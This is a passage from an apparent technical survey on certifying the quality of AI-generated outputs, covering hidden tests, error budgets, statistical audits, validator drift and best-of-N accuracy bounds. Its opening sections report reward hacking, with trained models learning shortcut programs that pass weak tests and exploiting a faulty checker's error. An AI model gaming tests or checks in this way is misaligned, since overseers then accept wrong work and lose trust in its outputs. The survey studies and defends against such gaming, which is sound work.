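But models can also learn shortcuts for individual problems if they see them often enough. Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, trained Qwen3-4B on 32 programming tasks with two or three tests each, going through the tasks about 30 times. The model couldn't change the tests. One task's examples used only the inputs 3 and 7, for which the answer is 1, and the model learned to return 1 for every number that is one less than a power of two, which is wrong for 15. Such programs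 made up 22.3% of its outputs during training. The model had learned from 3,000 examples of cheating beforehand, so this rate may be higher than an ordinary model's.

### Hidden tests, new inputs and their costs

The most direct protection is a hidden test suite. The generator can use the visible tests without limit, and the company then runs the final program on K random invoices that played no part in writing it. A program in B passes this last test with probability at most δ, whether or not it memorised the visible answers. The drawback is that the generator can't learn from the labelled invoices the company holds back. Each time the company sends a program back for failing the hidden suite, it also reveals a little about that suite, so the limits on feedback apply there too.

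Drawing new inputs for every attempt makes a lookup table nearly useless at first, because 100 stored answers cover only 0.2% of the archive. But this protection weakens if the messages keep revealing answers. If each round shows the model another 100 random invoices with their dates, it will have seen about 63% of the archive after 500 rounds and 80% after about 800. A program that stored all those dates would then have a pass rate of 0.8 on the archive and might still fail on every new invoice.

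For code, a computer can easily generate new test inputs, but the correct outputs have to come from a trusted source. Lu and colleagues generated five new inputs per task from its description and ran the passing programs on them. When the programs disagreed, an AI model generated extra tests, and a reference solution provided the correct outputs. They did this during training, so the tests were updated as the model being trained found new shortcuts. The rate of wrong programs that passed fell from 22.3% to 2.1%. The method needs a reference solution or other trusted programs, and mistakes shared by all the passing programs are harder to find.

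AI-written tests also reject correct programs. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), 61.9% of the tests that language models wrote to repair weak suites failed on the known correct fix, so a developer has to run every new test on a correct program before using it. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports that on one problem, generated tests cut the false-positive rate from 20.3% to 3.0% but also cut the share of correct solutions accepted from 100% to 80.5%. If the false-positive rate here means the share of wrong programs accepted, then f/t, the ratio of that share to the share of correct programs accepted, falls from 0.203 to 0.037, and the odds that an accepted program is wrong fall by a factor of 5.4. That makes the tests worth using for filtering, even though they reject about a fifth of the correct programs.

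In SpecBench, making the visible tests more demanding had mixed results. When the agents could also see tests that combined features, the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests fell from 35 to 9 percentage points on the database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler task, and barely changed on several others.

In training, an occasional exact check can replace a better validator. When Egashira and colleagues used the exact checker on one step in ten, the models that had stopped improving mostly recovered. In the "python" case, accuracy still collapsed unless the exact checker was used every second step. In most cases the faulty checker's false-accept rate still rose to 100%, because the models learned to give right answers and trigger the error at the same time. The faulty checker could therefore no longer filter the trained model's outputs, even though the training had worked.

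### An error budget for all the checks

A system that runs for a year makes thousands of checks, and its developer may want to limit the chance that any of them accepts a bad output. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* proves a general rule for this. Let α_i be a limit on the probability that check i accepts an incorrect conclusion. If this limit holds given any possible history of earlier checks, then

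P(at least one of N checks accepts an incorrect conclusion) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_N.

The checks don't have to be independent. The bound Rδ for revised programs is the special case where "incorrect" means "in B" and every α_i is δ, and the proof is the same.

The difficult condition is that each limit must hold after every possible history. A low average error rate on a fixed collection of wrong answers doesn't establish this. Suppose a validator accepts one in a thousand of a developer's known bad programs, all because of the same gap in its tests. If the third rejection message reveals the gap, the fourth program can exploit it and pass with certainty. The correct value of α₄ is then 1, so the sum guarantees nothing, even though ten checks at the average rate would give a total risk of at most 1%. The paper concludes that where a developer can't defend the condition, the bound is a design target,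 not a measured guarantee.

Reusing a suite also breaks the condition, even if the generator has no access to it. Once a bad program has passed, an identical copy will pass again, so δ can't be the limit for the next check.

When the condition does hold, the number of trials needed per check grows slowly with the budget. Suppose the company handles 1,000 requests a year with up to ten attempts each, and wants at most a 1% chance of releasing any program in B during the year. With a margin of 0.2, each of the 10,000 checks needs 173 new trials, about twice the 87 needed for the same assurance on a single request. But the total could reach 1.73 million trials, which is a problem if a clerk has to label a new invoice for each one.

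The company can reduce this by using the visible tests for all the revisions and applying the error budget only to the final decision. Each request then gets one hidden check on new invoices, and the system abstains if the program fails. With 1,000 checks instead of 10,000, each needs 144 invoices, for a total of 144,000. However, the system returns nothing on some requests where another revision would have succeeded.

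## Measuring the bad share directly by auditing accepted outputs

A developer can also measure the bad share without knowing the validator's error rates. They draw a random sample of accepted outputs, have a trusted reviewer label each one good or bad, and calculate from the labels how large the bad share could be.

In the invoice example, a quarter of the accepted programs still misread American dates after 2,000 trials each, because the archive contained no American invoices. An accountant who knows how Americans write dates and inspects 20 accepted programs has a 99.7% chance of finding at least one that misreads them.

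### When the sample contains no bad outputs

Suppose the bad share is b and the reviewer labels n accepted outputs, each drawn independently. All n are good with probability (1 − b)^n. If the reviewer finds nothing bad, we can rule out every value of b that would have made such a clean sample less than 5% likely. The largest value left solves (1 − b)^n = 0.05, so with 95% confidence

b ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

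For large n, this limit is close to ln(20)/n, or roughly 3/n. With 299 clean labels the limit is 0.997%, which is enough to certify a bad share below 1%. Hoeffding's inequality is loose for rates this close to zero and would require about 15,000 clean labels for the same result.

The method's 95% confidence level means that if the bad share is 1% or more, at most one audit in twenty will find no bad outputs and wrongly certify the share as below 1%.

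### When the sample contains some

Clopper and Pearson published the general version in 1934. If the reviewer finds k bad outputs among n, the 95% upper limit is the bad share at which the probability of finding k or fewer is exactly 5%. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) gives a short proof that the limit is valid for outputs a system has selected. The limit falls below the true bad share only if the reviewer finds so few bad outputs that a count that low or lower has a probability under 5%, and such counts occur less than 5% of the time.

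For example, the mathematical reader mentioned earlier checked 101 accepted counterexamples and found 2 that were wrong. If those 101 were a random sample, the estimated bad share is 2%, with an upper limit of 6.1%.

*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) applies the same formula to a sample of known attacks, counting those that a safety filter missed, to get an upper limit on the filter's false-accept rate. Applying the formula to a sample of accepted outputs, and counting the bad ones, gives an upper limit on the bad share.

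A developer who requires a sample with no bad outputs will often reject a system that meets the target. The table shows how many labels are needed to certify a bad share below 1% and how often two acceptable systems would pass.

| Bad outputs allowed | Labels needed | Chance of passing if the bad share is 0.1% | Chance of passing if the bad share is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
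| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
| 3 | 773 | 99% | 46% |

The developer has to choose a row before the audit starts. Suppose they label 299 outputs, find one bad, and then continue to 473, passing the system if they find no more. A system with a bad share of exactly 1% passes this two-stage audit 7.6% of the time, not 5%. The developer can correct for this by splitting the 5% between the stages. With 2.5% for each, passing at the first stage requires 368 labels with no bad outputs.

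### What the audit assumes

The audit doesn't depend on how the validator works. It still works if the trials are dependent, the test measures the wrong thing, the acceptance rate is unknown, or the developer reused one test suite for every candidate, because random sampling from the finished batch supplies all the independence the calculation needs. For a batch of 1,000 outputs, 258 clean labels are enough to rule out ten or more bad ones.

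The audited sample has to be random. In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026), a panel of language models found major errors in 6.9% of 3,000 machine-translated items. The sample deliberately overrepresented risky items, and in the riskiest 500 the rate was 28.0%. After weighting each risk group by its size in the whole collection, the estimate fell to 2.9%. Sampling mostly easy outputs is a more dangerous mistake, because it makes the bad share look too small.

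A developer can sample separately from each group if they weight the results. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice questions, grouped by the model's stated confidence. With 200 labels, the typical error in its estimated accuracy was 2.5 percentage points when each group got labels in proportion to its size, and 4.6 points when every group got the same number. Sampling at random without groups would give about 2.8 points, so proportional sampling helped a little, while splitting the labels equally was worse than not grouping.

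The labels also have to be correct. If the reviewer misses a random fifth of the bad outputs, certifying a bad share below 1% takes 373 clean labels instead of 299. That is a small increase, but more labels won't help if the reviewer misses the same kind of error every time. An accountant who checks the invoice programs only against the old archive, for example, would approve the ones that misread American dates.

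Expert labels can be wrong more often than the bad-output rate they are supposed to certify. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) re-examined a public set of 200 AI-written solutions to hard mathematics problems. Experts with PhD-level training had annotated every step and found no error in 42 of them. Five of those 42 were invalid. Four contained a false step, and one left out a necessary half of the proof. At that error rate of 12%, 299 outputs labeled "good" would include about 36 bad ones.

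Automatic labels have similar problems. *VerifierBench* started with 267 tasks from existing benchmarks and dropped 45 because the software that checks their solutions had defects. For 35 of the 45, the software counted skipped tests as passed.

The audit's result applies to the generator, validator and requests at the time of sampling. Any of them can change, and training on the accepted outputs changes the generator. In the earlier model with 42% hard requests, unlimited retries gave a bad share of 28%. If hard requests later rise to 60%, the bad share rises to 39% even with the same generator and validator, so the developer needs a new audit.

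### Rare harms

A clean audit of n accepted outputs gives an upper limit of about 3/n on the bad share, so showing that fewer than one accepted output in a million is bad takes about three million clean labels. At a minute each, that is 50,000 hours of work, or roughly 28 years for one full-time reviewer. If the audit finds one bad output, it needs 4.7 million labels to show the same thing.

Automatic trials take far less effort than an audit for the errors they can detect. With an acceptance rate of 0.5 and a margin of 0.2, 182 independent trials per candidate limit the share of low-pass-rate candidates among those accepted to one in a million. That bound doesn't cover bad outputs with high pass rates, and an audit is the only method discussed so far that counts both kinds. Even if trials make the first kind extremely rare, an audit of 299 outputs can't show that the total bad share is below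 about 1%.

### Measuring the validator gets harder as the generator improves

To certify that the false-accept rate, rather than the bad share, is below 1%, the developer needs 299 bad outputs, all of which the validator rejects. If the generator is wrong half the time, the reviewer has to label about 600 random outputs to find that many. If it is wrong 1% of the time, the reviewer has to label about 29,900. In both cases, certifying that the bad share is below 1% takes 299 accepted outputs, all labelled good.

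Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, study this problem for a validator that checks one requirement out of several. In their GSM8K experiment, an answer succeeds only if it is correct and the model puts it in a box, and one validator scores only whether the answer is boxed. They measure its *AUC*, the probability that it scores a random successful output above a random failed one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

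Let w be the share of failed outputs that have the box but a wrong answer. Then

AUC = (1 − w) × (AUC against outputs without the box) + w × (AUC against boxed wrong answers).

The last AUC is about 0.5 because a validator that checks only for the box can't distinguish boxed wrong answers from boxed right ones. During training, the generator's use of the box rose from 42% to 98% of outputs, and w rose from 0.16 to 0.96. The validator's overall AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.51, although its AUC against outputs without the box was still 0.995.

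The direct remedy is to label failed outputs and measure the validator only on those without the box. Cieślak and Łubiński prove that the number of labels needed for a given precision is proportional to 1/(1 − w), and that no analysis of randomly chosen failures can improve on this by more than a constant factor. To find 100 outputs without the box, the reviewer would need to label about 119 failures before training and 2,500 after it.

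Labelling more outputs doesn't make it possible to measure a validator's AUC if none of them are bad. In another experiment, generators designed programs that analyse heart recordings within limits on time and memory. After training, four Llama generators produced no designs over the limits in any of the sets that could have been used to measure the validator's AUC.

A developer who sees the AUC fall may retrain the validator on the new generator's outputs. Cieślak and Łubiński tried this on the heart-recording task, using overall success as the label. The retrained validators were worse at recognising designs over the limits in all 40 comparisons, and using them as a filter let more such designs through. Retraining with correct labels for the limits didn't always help either, because the new outputs contained too few violations to learn from. Adding designs from the untrained generator to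 the retraining data prevented nearly all the damage. These validators were small classifiers, so the result may not apply to language models used as judges.

These are measurements of how a validator treats failed outputs, so they belong with the false-accept rate. None of them gives the bad share.

### Correcting a judge's verdicts instead of labelling outputs

Choi and colleagues compared two ways of spending human labels to estimate p, the share of a model's answers that are correct before any filtering. One is to label a random sample of answers. The other is to use the labels to measure an AI judge's error rates, have the judge grade a huge number of answers, and correct the result. Since the judge accepts A = pt + (1 − p)f of the answers,

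p = (A − f)/(t − f).

Any error in the measured f or t carries over to p, and dividing by t − f magnifies it when the judge accepts right and wrong answers at similar rates. Using a judge reduced the number of labels needed for only 6 of 56 model-judge pairs on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, and for none on MMMU-Pro, where the questions include images.

Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet correcting its verdicts took four times as many labels as grading the answers directly. In the best pair, GPT-5.5 judged the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, and correction took about 30% fewer labels than direct grading. These comparisons favour the judge because they leave out its calls and the work of finding enough wrong answers to measure f.

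### Reviewing every output that passes

In research mathematics, correct solutions are so rare that experts may want to read everything the validator accepts, to be sure of finding them. Nie and colleagues designed a validator for this case. It may reject at most a small fraction of the valid solutions, such as 5%, and within that limit it should reject as many invalid ones as possible. Both quantities are error rates for a known class of solutions: the false-reject rate, 1 − t, and the false-accept rate, f. The paper then combines them into the average number of solutions an expert reads for each valid one:

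1 + (1 − p)f/(pt).

The second term is the odds that an accepted solution is bad, so this cost depends on the bad share.

The validator, OSVerify, works in two stages. First, a language model splits the solution into smaller and smaller parts and looks for possible errors in each. A language model then examines every proposed error 16 times, deciding each time whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. OSVerify rejects the solution if any error gets enough votes. The idea is that checking a specific objection is easier than judging a whole proof.

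Nie and colleagues compared OSVerify with 16 votes on the whole solution, using the model gpt-oss-120b on 108 solutions to Putnam competition problems. With at most 5% of valid solutions rejected, voting caught 38.4% of the invalid ones and OSVerify caught 70.4%. After further training of the model that checks the errors, OSVerify caught 89.6%. The table shows what these rates would mean if only 1% of candidate solutions were valid and the validator rejected exactly 5% of those.

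| Validator | False-accept rate | Solutions read per valid one | Bad share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes on the whole solution | 61.6% | 65 | 98.5% |
| OSVerify | 29.6% | 32 | 96.9% |
| OSVerify with training | 10.4% | 12 | 91.6% |

The best validator cuts the experts' reading by more than four-fifths, but over 90% of the solutions it accepts are still wrong. It is useful because an expert reads every accepted solution before anybody relies on it.

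The researchers chose the rejection threshold for these results using the same solutions they tested on. They also ran a fairer test of untrained OSVerify, with a threshold set on 100 valid solutions to other problems. OSVerify rejected 45 of the 58 invalid solutions and 2 of the 50 valid ones. With so few valid solutions, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the false-reject rate is 12%, so the test doesn't establish that the rate is below 5%.

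Tools like this can also help the reviewers. Nie and colleagues ran OSVerify with stronger models on 11 mathematics preprints by OpenAI. It found mistakes in all 11. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions held after corrections. In another paper, it found a mistake that human readers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed.

### Certifying accuracy for many numbers of draws

A developer choosing N for best-of-N sampling may want to know how accuracy depends on it. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026) certifies the accuracy of the selected answer for every N up to some maximum. Best-of-N always releases an answer, so the bad share of released answers is one minus this accuracy. The method doesn't use the validator's false-accept rate.

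If the developer chooses N after seeing the intervals for every N, separate 95% intervals are not enough. Sarkar and Baichoo therefore require all the intervals to be correct at once with 95% probability.

Their method saves effort by covering every question on a fixed list. Suppose a model always gets the same half of the questions right and the other half wrong. An audit that picks questions at random will misestimate the accuracy if it draws more from one half than the other, but an audit that includes every question once will get it exactly. Real models are less extreme, but in the stored data that the researchers examined, about three-quarters of the variance at N = 64 came from differences between questions.

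The audit measures how much randomness remains within each question by generating two independent series of answers and comparing the answer selected from each. If one is right and the other wrong, the outcome for that question depends on chance. The audit repeats this with new pairs of series until every interval is narrow enough, and it stops generating long series once only the intervals for small N are still too wide.

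The audit also needs few labels. Within a series, the selected answer changes only when a new answer scores higher than every earlier one, so only those answers need labels. If no scores tie, the k-th answer is a new best with probability 1/k, so a series of 64 needs about 4.7 labels on average.

Sarkar and Baichoo tested this on 100 MMLU-Pro questions with the model gpt-6-luna. The score was the average log-probability that the model gave to the words of its own answer. To get every accuracy up to N = 64 within about 3.1 percentage points, the designs needed:

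| Method | Answers generated | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Paired audit | 79,133 | $1.91 |
| Fixed sample, exact binomial limits | 192,000 | $4.61 |
| Fixed sample, Hoeffding's inequality | 262,400 | $6.31 |

The paired audit used 6,160 labels. They cost almost nothing because software compared each answer with a key, but labeling would be the main expense if a person had to grade the answers.

In a separate set of about 409,000 answers, selecting the highest-scoring of 64 answers reduced the bad share only from 26.4% to 23.3%. At least one of the 64 was correct on 96.0% of the questions, so selecting by score usually failed to pick a correct answer when the first one was wrong.

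On 185 stored collections of scored answers, the paired audit typically needed 26% fewer answers than the most efficient competing method for N up to 64, and 47% fewer for N up to 1,024. It never missed the true accuracy in 3,255 runs, some on other collections. But when the researchers allowed an error of 6.25 points, it needed more answers than the most efficient competitor on all 185 collections, because its first two visits to every question already used more answers than a simpler design needed.

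The guarantee covers only the questions on the list. To extend it to new questions of the same kind, the developer has to draw the list at random and widen every interval. With 100 questions and 64 values of N, the paper's formula adds about 20 percentage points to each side of an interval at 95% confidence. Reducing this to 3.1 points takes about 4,000 questions, however many answers the model generates for each.
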